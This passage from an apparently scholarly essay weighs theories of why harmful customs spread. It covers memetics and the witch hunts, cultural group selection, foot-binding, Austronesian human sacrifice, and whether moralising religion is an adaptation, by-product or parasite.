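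| Witchcraft is an exceptional crime, exempt from the usual limits on torture | Far more suspects confessed |

The German city of Trier and its surroundings suffered one of the worst outbreaks of witch-hunting around 1590. After a long spell of bad weather, rumours of witchcraft spread, and a boy described a sabbat and named people he had seen there. The courts lowered their standards of proof. Interrogators in earlier trials had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from each suspect, but one suspect in the Trier region gave 60.

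A made-up calculation shows how much the number of names each suspect gives matters. Suppose a court arrests and tortures one in 25 of the new people named. If each suspect gives 20 names, that leads to an average of 0.8 more suspects, and a hunt that begins with ten people ends after about 50. With 60 names, each suspect leads to 2.4 more, and the total reaches about 230 in four rounds, counting the original ten as the first.

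The victims included Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. In the nearby territory of St. Maximin, the hunters killed around 500 people, a fifth of the population, according to ProSocial World's *Witch-Hunting* (2023). The idea still spread, because news sheets, sermons and manuals had carried the story to places that had not yet had hunts. Later hunts in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg shared the features that had made Trier so deadly, including large sabbats, child witnesses and weak standards of proof.

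Other versions of the belief had milder results. In the province of Holland, people who believed in the sabbat at all tended to imagine a modest dance nearby with a few witches, and persecutions there seldom went beyond a few executions. Hofhuis and Boudry conclude that selection shaped these beliefs. Many ideas about witches circulated, and those that happened to set off large hunts got the most publicity, so more people adopted them. Over many rounds, the beliefs became better at producing large hunts, although nobody had designed them to.

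The friar Heinrich Kramer deliberately tried to spread witch-hunting by publishing the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487, but he mentioned the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in the trials followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not realise how much the sabbat would help his cause. Historians have offered other explanations, such as the book's rigid scholarly format. Whatever the reason, the best-known promoter of the hunts neglected their most contagious element, so his intentions cannot explain how the system came to work so well.

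### Whether anyone gained

Scholars have proposed many beneficiaries of the witch hunts: the clergy, the rich, urban elites, men, and accusers seeking money. Others thought the whole community gained by uniting against a common enemy, much as Kluckhohn argued for the Navaho. Hofhuis and Boudry report that most specialists now reject all these explanations. The surviving documents show people warning one another about a danger they seem to have truly feared, and they don't discuss how to subdue women or the poor. Trials were expensive, and the persecutors rarely ended up with the property of the condemned. Women often made the accusations, and about a quarter of the victims were men.

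The witch hunts did not strengthen communities either. Trier lost its reputation as well as hundreds of lives, and within a few decades its city chroniclers looked back on the trials with anguish. Large hunts seldom happened twice in the same place, which is hard to explain if the first one had done the community good. They also came and went too quickly for witch-hunting groups to outlast others.

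Leeson and Russ argue that witch trials did benefit the Catholic and Protestant churches, which competed for followers by showing that they could protect people from the Devil. They compared records of more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries with over 400 battles between Catholics and Protestants. Trials were more common where the two churches fought harder, while weather, income and the strength of the state mattered little by comparison. This would explain why Spain, Italy and Portugal, which stayed firmly Catholic, had few witch trials.

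Leeson and Russ acknowledge that most historians have dismissed religious rivalry as unimportant. Their figures are good evidence that it mattered, but they do not show that hunting witches won converts. Religious war could have made people more afraid of the Devil without any church planning to benefit from it, and Protestants used the hunts in Trier to discredit the Catholic city. Even so, some churchmen may have hunted witches because they expected to gain by it, and Hofhuis and Boudry's claim that no one benefited substantially is less secure than they suggest.

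Many historians of witchcraft distrust every general theory of the hunts, including Darwinian ones. Robin Briggs has called for closer attention to local differences, and Julian Goodare writes that an accusation of witchcraft "was really about witchcraft". Some of them nevertheless describe the process Hofhuis and Boudry have in mind. In Brian Levack's account, an inquisitor took his questions from a manual and added a new detail from a confession or his imagination, which later manuals then included. Historians have also called the hunts contagious or parasitic, though only as figures of speech.

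Margaret Farrell, a doctoral student in the philosophy of biology, argues in Nautilus that the theory of memes adds nothing to this. She says torture and forced naming made the trials self-reinforcing, and calling the beliefs selfish only restates this. She is right that a single hunt can be explained without memes. But Hofhuis and Boudry also want to explain why self-reinforcing beliefs came together over more than a century, and selection is a real answer to that. However, they have little evidence for it. They describe a few famous hunts that influenced later ones, but they don't count how many versions of the belief arose or show what happened to the versions that didn't spread.

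The comparison with parasites also depends on who was harmed. A parasite harms its host, and the host of a belief is the person who holds it. But most of the harm of the witch hunts fell on the accused. An accuser who got rid of an enemy and never came under suspicion lost little by believing in witches. The comparison works best for people such as Flade, who helped run the trials and then died in them, and for whole communities in which nearly everyone shared the belief and nobody was safe.

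### Whether ideas are copied well enough to evolve

Critics of memetics often complain that culture does not come in units. Dawkins asked whether a symphony is one meme or many, and answered that a meme is whatever people copy as a piece, which may be a whole symphony or a single phrase from it. That answer is adequate if the theory requires only that some versions spread more than others. A historian can compare towns that believed in large witches' sabbats with towns that believed in small ones without deciding how many memes that belief contains.

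Low copying fidelity is a more serious problem. Dawkins admitted he was on shaky ground, since people change an idea nearly every time they retell it. But selection can work despite many copying errors. Suppose that rival versions of a story are neither gaining nor losing carriers, while each carrier of a new version teaches it to 1.5 people. If a third of those learners garble it, the new version also keeps the same number of carriers (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). If fewer do, it spreads. A complicated system of ideas needs more accurate copying to develop, because each improvement has to last until the next one arrives. Witch trials made such copying possible because interrogators could ask one suspect after another the same questions and torture them until they agreed.

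The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a deeper objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). One item can cause another that closely resembles it, even though the second inherits nothing from the first. For example, one person's yawn sets off another's, but nobody learns how to yawn from seeing it done. Sperber thinks much of culture works partly this way, with people taking a few cues from what they see or hear and rebuilding the rest from what they already know and expect. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008) calls such processes constructive, in contrast to preservative ones, which keep what the learner received.

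When people rebuild an idea from memory, they can make it common even if it has no advantage in spreading. Suppose a story has two versions, and people are equally likely to retell whichever one they remember. Three in ten of those who hear version A remember it as version B, while only one in ten of those who hear B remember it as A. Version B will settle at 75 per cent of all tellings (0.3 ÷ 0.4) because it suits human memory better.

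This objection still stands when the theory requires only that some versions spread more than others, because it offers another reason why some become common. We cannot infer from an idea's popularity alone that selection has fitted it for spreading. The objection also applies to the witch persecutions. Europeans told stories of secret night meetings and cannibal feasts about Jews and heretics before they told them about witches, so such tales may come easily to frightened people. Selection and rebuilding can also work together, and *Cultural Selection* (2024), by the philosopher Tim Lewens, combines the two.

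Richerson and Boyd accept much of this criticism. They think that cultural variants resemble genes only loosely, and they reject the idea that culture must consist of small, faithfully copied pieces. For Blackmore, the main difference is that memes in her theory evolve for their own benefit, while genes are still the ultimate beneficiaries in theories like Richerson and Boyd's. This overstates the gap, since the value that Richerson and Boyd's career-minded teachers pass on spreads much as a harmful meme would. The two sides still differ over customs they have not yet studied. Richerson and Boyd would guess that such a custom is useful, while a committed memeticist would make no guess.

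### People as judges of what they adopt

Dawkins's comparison with viruses assumes that people are easy to infect. He argued that children are built to absorb their culture quickly and so cannot help absorbing some nonsense with it. *Epistemic Vigilance*, a 2010 article by Sperber, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and several colleagues, argues instead that if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer did them any good, and communication would break down. People still talk and listen, so listeners must be checking what they hear. Sperber added in a later paper that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant.

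Mercier extended the argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which holds that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. They compare a new claim with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. An idea that has spread widely has therefore passed these checks with many people.

Vigilance of this kind protects people better from liars than from honest mistakes. A villager who feared witches was usually sincere, and often had no reason to mislead the neighbours. Checking a claim against existing beliefs also helps only if those beliefs are sound. A report of witches in the next valley seemed plausible to someone who was already sure the Devil was active in the world.

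The anthropologist Manvir Singh has developed the most complete account of how people shape culture by choosing. Singh (2022), in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, argues that people judge beliefs and practices by how well they seem to serve their goals, and keep and pass on the ones that seem best. Over many generations, this produces practices that look more and more effective. Some are effective, as with good tools. But Singh says people refine magic and ritual in the same way, because these also appear to work. Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, uses the term "super-attractors" for the elaborate and strikingly similar traditions of magic and religion that societies around the world have developed.

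A practice can seem to work for centuries while doing harm, even if nobody is gullible and everyone wants the patients to get well. Suppose 80 per cent of people with some illness recover within a week if left alone, and bleeding them lowers this to 75 per cent. A healer who bleeds patients will see three out of four get better, so both healer and patients have good reason to be pleased. To have a reasonable chance of detecting the harm, someone would need to compare about 1,100 patients who were bled with 1,100 who were not, which no village healer could do.

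*Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, a commentary on Singh, argues that people learn their goals from one another and that these goals change along with the practices meant to achieve them. A society can therefore teach its members to want something and also give them a practice that seems to provide it. Early modern Europeans, for example, wanted protection from the Devil's servants, which nobody would have wanted without first learning to believe in them.

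Singh's theory can account for many features of the witch trials that Hofhuis and Boudry attribute to selfish memes. A judge who wanted to uncover witches would have thought torture worked very well, because it produced confessions. Belief in the sabbat would have seemed just as useful, since it led the judge to more suspects. And if a town burned witches after an unusually bad harvest, the next harvest would probably have been better anyway, so the burnings would have seemed to work.

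### How to tell a parasitic idea from one that seems useful

Both theories allow harmful ideas to spread, so we can't tell which is right from the harm alone. They differ over why one version of an idea spreads further than another. According to Singh, it does so because people judge that it serves their goals better. If the idea is a parasite, the more successful version spreads because it causes more people to encounter and adopt it, whatever they think of its results. The best test is therefore to compare two versions that people consider equally useful, one of which generates more publicity or converts. If that version regularly spreads further, people's judgments cannot explain why. The case for a parasite would be stronger still if it spread further even though people thought it worked less well.

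The difference between Trier and Holland falls short of such a comparison. Large hunts attracted more attention than small ones, but they may also have impressed officials elsewhere as better ways of finding witches. The hunt that began in Ellwangen in 1610 became a model for others because of its bureaucratic efficiency, which suggests that officials were judging results. Trier, where people had seen the results of a large hunt for themselves, never again held one on that scale.

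Better evidence might come from the towns that learned of the Trier trials secondhand. Some writers presented the trials as a victory over the Devil, and others as a disgrace. If towns that had read hostile accounts took up child witnesses and large sabbats as readily as towns that had read admiring ones, then exposure mattered more than judgment, and the belief behaved like a parasite. If only the admiring accounts had this effect, people were choosing a method they wrongly thought successful. Hofhuis and Boudry do not make this comparison. On the evidence they do give, the belief seemed useful to most people who adopted it, and selection for large hunts probably made it deadlier. The remedy depends on whether exposure or judgment mattered more, because honest reports of the damage would discourage people who were choosing by results but could help to spread an idea that people adopt just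 from hearing it.

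## Customs that help groups or rulers at individuals' expense

A custom can harm most of the people who follow it and still spread if it helps their community defeat or outgrow its neighbours. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin suggested that tribes whose members were brave, obedient and ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich have developed this idea into a theory of cultural group selection, in which customs spread because groups that have them do better than groups that don't. Kulveit and colleagues rely on much the same process when they argue that competition among communities tends to remove ruinous customs.

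Groups can gain on their rivals through conquest, imitation or migration. Conquest seldom requires killing everyone on the losing side. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* notes that survivors of a defeated group may quickly join the winners, so the group's customs can disappear even though its people do not. The Comanche of the North American plains took captives whose children or grandchildren grew up as Comanche. Without any violence, people can imitate a neighbouring group that seems to be prospering. They can also migrate from a badly run group to a better one and adopt its customs.

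All three routes require groups to stay different. Genetic differences between neighbours soon fade when people intermarry, but cultural differences can last because newcomers adopt local ways. Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, gives the example of women who marry into a dominant culture. Their children get half their genes from their mothers but may speak only their fathers' language.

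### When a costly custom can spread

Suppose that following a custom lowers a person's fitness by *C* compared with others in the same group. Suppose also that a group in which everyone follows it has an average fitness higher by *B* than a group in which nobody does. Let *F* be the share of all the variation in the custom that lies between groups, which leaves 1 − *F* within them. Competition between groups then favours the custom in proportion to *BF*, while competition within groups works against it in proportion to *C*(1 − *F*). The custom spreads if *BF* is greater than *C*(1 − *F*), or:

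*B*/*C* > (1 − *F*)/*F*

*F* ranges from zero, when the same share of people follows the custom in every group, to one, when everyone in some groups follows it and nobody in the others does. At zero, no benefit to the group is large enough to outweigh the cost to individuals, and at one, that cost no longer matters.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, estimated *F* for neighbouring populations. They measured cultural differences using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. The table uses the median thresholds that Khan reports.

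| | Genes | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation between groups (*F*) | 0.0032 | 0.066 |
| *B*/*C* must exceed | 311.5 | 14.15 |
| Group gain needed to outweigh an individual cost of 1 per cent | about 312 per cent | about 14 per cent |

A gene for self-sacrifice would have to make a group's members more than four times as successful at leaving descendants, which is hardly credible. A 14 per cent gain is still large, but better defence or fairer water sharing might achieve it.

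Bell and colleagues acknowledge that modern nations may be a poor guide to the small populations of the distant past. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied people who may live more like those populations. They asked 759 herders from four ethnic groups in northern Kenya about 49 social norms. Between ethnic groups, *F* ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, so the required ratio of benefit to cost was between about 4 and 10. Between clans and territorial sections of the same ethnic group, *F* was only 0.002 to 0.058, so the required ratio was 16 or more. If group selection shaped these norms, the herders should feel much more obliged to help members of their own ethnic group, including strangers, than to help outsiders.

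Handley and Mathew tested this with short stories in which one character could help or harm another. People were less willing to endorse helping someone from a culturally distant group, and a rise in *F* from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that they would. Norms about raiding predicted their answers best. But cultural and geographic distance were closely correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate. The Rendille endorsed helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan. The Rendille are few and depend on the friendship of their stronger neighbours, and Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out this norm deliberately.

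### Group extinction in New Guinea

*Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* gives the rates as 1.6 to 31.3 per cent per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Among the Mae Enga, where war killed about 35 per cent of men, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each generation. A clan usually disappeared when it lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same research for a lower figure, 10 per cent every 25 years.

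Soltis and colleagues calculated that, at these rates, a custom that helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a custom cuts a clan's risk of dying out in each generation from 20 to 10 per cent, and that the surviving clans divide to fill the gaps. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, per generation. The custom takes about 37 generations, or some 930 years, to spread from one clan in ten to nine in ten. If it lowered the risk only from 17 to 16 per cent, the same spread would take about 9,000 years.

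Harmful customs disappear just as slowly. Over a millennium, conquest might eliminate a custom that doubled a group's risk of destruction, but it would have little effect on one that made people sick or miserable without making their group much weaker. Conditions may also change several times in that period, so a custom that strengthened a group at first could later weaken it. Short-lived harms such as the witch hunts end before group extinction can have much effect.

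Turchin adds that New Guinea's wars were mostly between clans that shared a culture, so when one Enga clan destroyed another, Enga customs survived. The island has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that one ethnic group rarely replaced another. Turchin attributes this to mountains and dense forest that kept wars small. On the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples repeatedly spread their languages across thousands of kilometres. New Guineans could therefore fight continually for centuries without removing a harmful custom that all the clans in an area shared.

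Imitation and migration can work faster because they don't require a group to collapse. But institutions are hard to copy, because outsiders rarely see how all the rules of another society fit together, and one family cannot try out a new legal system on its own.

### How punishment sustains useless norms

The main reason groups might keep different customs is that punishment can sustain cooperation or any other behaviour, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) argued in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose obeying a norm costs each villager 5 units of wealth a year, and ten neighbours will each make a violator lose 1 unit through fines, insults or refusals to help. Breaking the norm saves 5 and costs 10, so everyone obeys. This is true whatever the norm requires. If a hundred villagers must all perform a useless ritual, the village loses 500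 units a year, but each villager is still better off obeying.

Punishing people is a burden, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) ask why anyone takes it on. Villagers who obey but leave the punishing to others enjoy the same order without that burden. One solution is for villagers to punish those who fail to punish. Another is a tendency to follow the majority, which could be enough to keep people punishing because the burden is very small once almost everyone obeys and punishment is seldom needed.

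People do punish in these ways, and not only to enforce useful rules. Handley and Mathew report that Turkana men beat and fine members of their age group who show cowardice on a cattle raid. Henrich points out that communities enforce food taboos and rituals with the same sanctions and damage to reputation that they use against selfishness. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had people in 16 places play a game in which players could contribute to a shared fund and pay to punish one another. In some places, players punished generous contributors as well as stingy ones, and cooperation there was low.

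Group selection could in principle favor useful norms over useless ones. If many groups have settled on different norms, each enforced by punishment, the groups with better norms should gradually outcompete the others. In this version of the theory nobody has to sacrifice anything, because punishment makes obeying in each person's interest. But punishment also makes a harmful norm as stable within its group as a useful one, so the norm lasts until competition with another group removes it or enough members agree to abandon it together.

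### Foot-binding

Foot-binding shows how a painful custom can last when any family that gives it up alone would be worse off. Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet tightly from early childhood, bending the toes under the sole and often crippling the girls for life. The custom began among the elite about a thousand years ago and had reached ordinary families in much of China by the nineteenth century.

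*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains foot-binding as a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Mackie argues that it began as a way for powerful men to control their many wives and concubines, and that other families adopted it in the hope of marrying their daughters into higher-ranking families. Once families generally expected brides to have bound feet, parents who spared their daughter risked leaving her unmarried. No family could end the practice alone, even though all of them might have preferred to be rid of it.

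Mackie's best evidence is how the custom ended. Reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that girls with natural feet would have men to marry. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, foot-binding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to almost zero by 1919, according to figures Mackie cites. A custom that had lasted for centuries disappeared in about a generation, as one would expect if each family's choice depended on what the others did.

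Later researchers questioned whether marriage was the main motive. Brown, Bossen and colleagues (2012), in *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, used survey data on more than 7,000 rural women and found that those with bound feet were no more likely to marry into a richer family. This counts against the idea that foot-binding was a reliable way to marry up. It is weaker evidence against Mackie's account of foot-binding as a convention, which requires only that families once feared their daughters would marry badly or not at all. Many of the women married while the custom was collapsing, when that fear had less basis.

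Bossen and Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, propose that parents bound girls' feet to keep them sitting at handwork that brought in income, such as spinning thread and weaving cloth. They conclude from interviews with elderly village women that foot-binding declined as factory-made yarn and cloth destroyed the market for this work. Shepherd (2018), in *Footbinding as Fashion*, disputes the labour explanation and puts more weight on status and on mothers' fear for their daughters' reputations.

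These accounts imply different patterns of decline. If labour was the main cause, foot-binding should have faded as factory goods reached each district, even where no families had pledged to stop. If foot-binding was a convention, it should have lasted until enough intermarrying families were ready to stop together, and then ended quickly. Trade and reform campaigns often arrived within the same few decades, so the speed of the change in Tinghsien does not show which account is right. Both causes may have contributed, with the loss of handwork making parents more willing to give up a convention they had kept out of fear.

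Mackie's account and the labour account also differ on who benefited from footbinding. In Mackie's, most families of the later period gained nothing from the custom as a whole, although each had reason to comply. In Bossen and Gates's labour account, parents profited from their daughters' work. The girls bore the injury in either case. The Manchus, who did not bind their own daughters' feet, conquered China in the seventeenth century and tried to ban the custom, but it continued for more than two hundred years afterwards.

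### Human sacrifice and rulers

Rulers have more power than parents to keep a custom going for their own benefit. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies*, Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2016) tested whether human sacrifice was such a custom among Austronesian peoples, who speak related languages from Madagascar across island Southeast Asia to Easter Island. Chiefs or priests usually ordered the killings, and the victims were typically slaves or others of low status. Occasions included a chief's funeral, the launch of a new boat and a breach of taboo.

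Watts and colleagues examined 93 traditional Austronesian societies. Human sacrifice occurred in 5 of the 20 egalitarian societies (25 per cent), 17 of the 46 with moderate differences of rank (37 per cent), and 18 of the 27 with strict hierarchies (67 per cent). This pattern could arise simply because powerful chiefs were better able to kill people, so the researchers used the family tree of Austronesian languages to reconstruct the likely order of changes. In the best-fitting models, ranked societies that practised sacrifice were less likely to lose their ranks and more likely to develop strictly inherited classes.

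The reconstruction is indirect because it infers societies' histories mostly from how they were when observers described them. It also leaves open whether sacrifice served only the rulers. A strict hierarchy might help a society organise for war, so sacrifice may have strengthened the group by strengthening its chiefs. Researchers who link belief in moralising gods to cooperation make a similar but more benign argument. Watts and colleagues did not test whether societies that practised sacrifice outlasted their neighbours. Their result is evidence that the custom protected rank, which those at the top had the most to gain from, whether or not everyone else gained too.

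### Objections to group selection

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that larger and better organised societies have displaced smaller ones throughout history, as farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. But he argues that supporters of group selection have combined theories that make different predictions. In one, people copy the majority even when doing so hurts them, and groups whose members sacrifice themselves in this way outcompete others. In another, punishment makes cooperation worthwhile for each person, so cooperating isn't a sacrifice. Other theorists say only that war between groups sustains burdensome institutions, and leave open how individuals come to support them.

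Smith finds little evidence for the blind conformity that the self-sacrifice version needs. In economic experiments, people tend to copy whoever is earning the most, and this often reduces cooperation because the highest earners are the most selfish. He also doubts that people's stated norms reliably guide what they do. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably took from higher-status neighbours, but they invest more in their daughters. The estimates of *F* rest largely on what people say they believe, so if behaviour varies less between groups than stated beliefs do, the thresholds in the table are too low.

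*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports a further doubt from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. People learn from many others and from their own experience, so a custom may have no clear line of descent for selection to act on. Part of Henrich's reply to another critic, the psychologist Steven Pinker, also answers Sterelny. Half of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book allow any amount of copying error, so the theory has never depended on exact copying. A group can also keep a norm for centuries while its members learn it in different ways, as long as they enforce roughly the same rule.

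Pinker thinks group selection isn't needed to explain why people cooperate with strangers. He thinks they do so because their minds evolved in small communities, where everyone was likely to meet again. Henrich answers that, if so, people who still live in such communities should be at least as fair to others in experiments as people in large societies. In fact, people from larger societies with more trade were fairer and more willing to punish unfairness, and those from some of the smallest were unwilling to punish at all. This is good evidence that cooperation depends on culture, but it does not show that competition between groups produced the difference. People who trade with strangers every day might have learned that they benefit from treating others fairly.

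Smith proposes instead that people assess their norms and reshape them in their own interests where they can. Individuals often do well when their group does, particularly in wartime, so self-interest frequently leads them to adopt rules that help the group. This explains many useful institutions without assuming centuries of conquest. It also implies that whoever has the most power to shape the rules will tend to benefit most from them.

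### Whose interests group competition serves

The three routes reward different things. Conquest rewards military strength, which benefits ordinary people to the extent that it requires them to be numerous, healthy and willing to fight. It also protects them from being conquered, which is a substantial benefit. But a strong army is compatible with slavery and with the misery of people who do not fight. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson point out in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* that political elites often choose to go to war, and they need not share the risks with the soldiers they send.

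Groups copy the customs of neighbours that look successful, and outsiders can see a neighbour's wealth and victories more easily than its daughters' pain. If chiefs decide which foreign customs to adopt, they will probably favour those that keep chiefs in power.

Migration comes closest to tracking what people want, because a group gains members by being a better place to live. But it reflects only the wishes of people who are free to leave and have somewhere better to go. A slave chosen for sacrifice was not free to leave, and a girl whose mother had bound her feet could not have walked far.

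## Whether religion is an adaptation, a by-product or a parasite

Theorists of culture have argued more about religion than about almost any other custom, because nearly every society has one and followers often give up a great deal of time, food and money for it, and sometimes remain celibate. Different theories of why customs spread make different predictions about religion.

| Account | Why religions spread | What to expect if it is right |
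|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | They help believers or their groups to survive and cooperate | Groups with demanding religions outlast others, and people who believe in watchful gods treat fellow believers better |
| By-product | Ordinary habits of mind make gods easy to imagine and remember | Gods everywhere resemble people with a few odd powers, whether or not believing in them does any good |
| Parasite | They have features that get them passed on | Successful religions win converts and hold on to doubters, while believers pay in health, children or happiness |

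The by-product account is compatible with either of the others. A belief that began as a side effect of how people think may later help or harm them, so evidence that religion helps people counts against the parasite account but not against the by-product account.

### Gods who watch

The psychologist Ara Norenzayan, with Henrich and others, has developed the best-known version of the adaptation account. People in a small band cooperate with relatives and with neighbours who will return the favour, but in a city of strangers a cheat can often escape notice. People who believe that a god sees everything and punishes wrongdoing have a reason to behave well even when nobody is looking. Groups that believe in such a god should cooperate on a larger scale, and their religion should spread as they defeat, absorb or impress other groups.

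Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested part of this theory in 2016 with 591 people in eight communities. *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 2,228 people, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to Hindus in Mauritius. In one game, each player sat alone with 30 coins, a two-coloured die and two cups, one for the player and one for an unnamed fellow believer in a distant village. Before each roll, the player chose a cup. One colour sent the coin to the chosen cup, and the other sent it to the other cup. An honest player would give the stranger about 15 coins. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but a low average across players showed that some had cheated.

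Players who rated their god highest for watching and punishing had 26 per cent higher odds of giving each coin to the stranger than those who rated it lowest (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 49 per cent). Someone who would otherwise have given 13 coins would give between 14 and 15. When the other cup belonged to a neighbour instead of the player, the increase in odds was 22 per cent. In a second game, players divided ten coins as they liked. Those who believed in a punishing god gave the stranger up to 1.25 more coins at their own expense, and up to 0.89 more at a neighbour's. How far people thought their god rewarded good behaviour made no difference.

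These are correlations, and generous people may imagine stricter gods. Lang and colleagues therefore reminded some players of their god before the game, for example by holding it in a temple. These players gave strangers of their own faith no more than players who had no reminder did. The researchers point out that most players without a reminder already split the coins almost evenly, which left little room for an increase. Other experiments have had mixed results. Reminders of supernatural punishment made the Ik of Uganda more generous, but a study of donations in several other communities found no clear link.

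*Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed data from the same project, whose researchers had asked players to list what angered their god. If moral gods make people cooperate, players who listed offences such as theft and violence should have given more to strangers, but the reanalysis found no reliable effect across the sites. Players who believed their god knew more and was readier to punish still tended to give more. So feeling watched may matter much more than whether the watcher cares about morality. Alternatively, as Bendixen and colleagues suggest, people may not connect a game with coins and cups to the things their god cares about.

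The theory also implies that a religion that helps its group compete might make people less fair to outsiders. Lang and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Players who believed in a punishing god tended to allocate more coins to people of another faith at Christian sites and fewer elsewhere, but the differences were uncertain. The researchers chose outsiders who were not in conflict with the players' community, so we can learn little about religious wars from the games.

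### Why demanding communes lasted longer

Religious rules about food, dress and prayer may keep out freeloaders. Suppose a commune's meals and housing are worth 10 units a month to anyone, and a committed member also values the shared life at 10. If the burden of following the rules is 12 units a month for each member, the committed member still gains 8, while someone who wants only the meals and housing loses 2 and stays away. Researchers call this costly signalling, because keeping burdensome rules is a sign of commitment that is hard to fake.

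Communes are a good test of the idea because they collapse if members will not work for one another. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the restrictions and rituals that 83 American communes imposed in the nineteenth century. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many as the secular ones and generally lasted longer. Communes with more requirements survived longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular. If strict rules worked only by deterring freeloaders, they should have helped both kinds of commune. Sosis has suggested that people accept a burden more willingly when they regard it as sacred.

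The result may not hold for other times. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after allowing for other differences. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, owned their land and had already lasted a long time. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because a commune's failure put its members at much greater risk in 1840 than it does now. But Bader and colleagues studied over five times as many communes, and their result is a reason not to treat the nineteenth-century pattern as a general law.

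A commune can also last a long time without its members leaving many descendants. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, kept their communities going for more than two centuries by taking in converts and orphans. Celibacy is highly maladaptive in the biological sense because it prevents reproduction, yet the group outlasted nearly all its secular rivals. Many Shakers chose this life as adults, and women shared in the sect's leadership at a time when few other institutions allowed it.

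### Whether moral gods came before large societies

If belief in watchful gods made large societies possible, it should appear before those societies or while they were growing. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, using Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies century by century. They covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years and combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into a single score for social complexity. They then looked for belief in gods or forces, such as karma, that punish people for wronging one another.

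Twelve regions had data from both before and after the first evidence of belief in moralising gods. On average, social complexity grew more than five times as fast before that evidence as after it. In ten of the twelve, moralising gods appeared within about a century of the society reaching a level of complexity typical of societies of a million people. Regular, standardised rituals appeared an average of 1,100 years before moralising gods. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that shared worship might have done more than moralising gods to bring large populations together.

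Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found a serious flaw in the analysis by Whitehouse and colleagues. The databank listed moralising gods as unknown for 490 of the 801 observations (61 per cent). Whitehouse and colleagues had treated such gods as absent in all of these cases, and had not mentioned this in describing their methods. Most of these observations were of small societies that left no writing. In the data for Hawaii, for example, moralising gods first appear when Europeans arrived and wrote down what people believed.

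The result also depended on how the gods' first appearances were dated. If a kingdom forms, grows rapidly and starts keeping written records within a century, a historian who dates its gods from the first surviving text will count most of the growth as having come before them. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by a century, the result reversed, and complexity grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. When they left out the unknown cases, their model put the likely origin of these beliefs roughly 600 to 1,400 years before the first record.

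Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the letter and rebuilt the analysis with more data. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising religion. In *Big Gods and big science*, a reply to commentators, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) argue that intense warfare and productive farming drove the growth of both large societies and moralising religion. The two would then occur together because they share causes, even if neither produces the other.

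Purzycki and other critics still object to the cases that the new analysis lists as "inferred absent". Turchin and colleagues answer that historians justified these judgments in more than 400 pages of notes and tables, which the critics appear not to have consulted. That is a much better basis than treating all missing data as evidence of absence. But historians still have to infer what people believed from what they left behind, and the ruins of a granary are easier to find than evidence that its builders feared punishment for stealing from it.

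Researchers still disagree about how recent moralising religion is. Reddish, Larson and Turchin (2025), in *Seshat History of Moralizing Religion*, describe religion's focus on how people treat one another as recent compared with belief in supernatural agents. Bendixen and colleagues cite ethnographic surveys and interviews indicating that people in small societies commonly expect spirits to punish moral offences, and they doubt databases that suggest otherwise. Neither position supports the original theory much. If moralising gods arrived late, they cannot have started the growth of large societies, and if nearly every small society already had them, they cannot explain why only some grew large. Moralising religion could still have been one of several things that helped large societies hold together and expand, but the 2022 reanalysis is evidence against that too.

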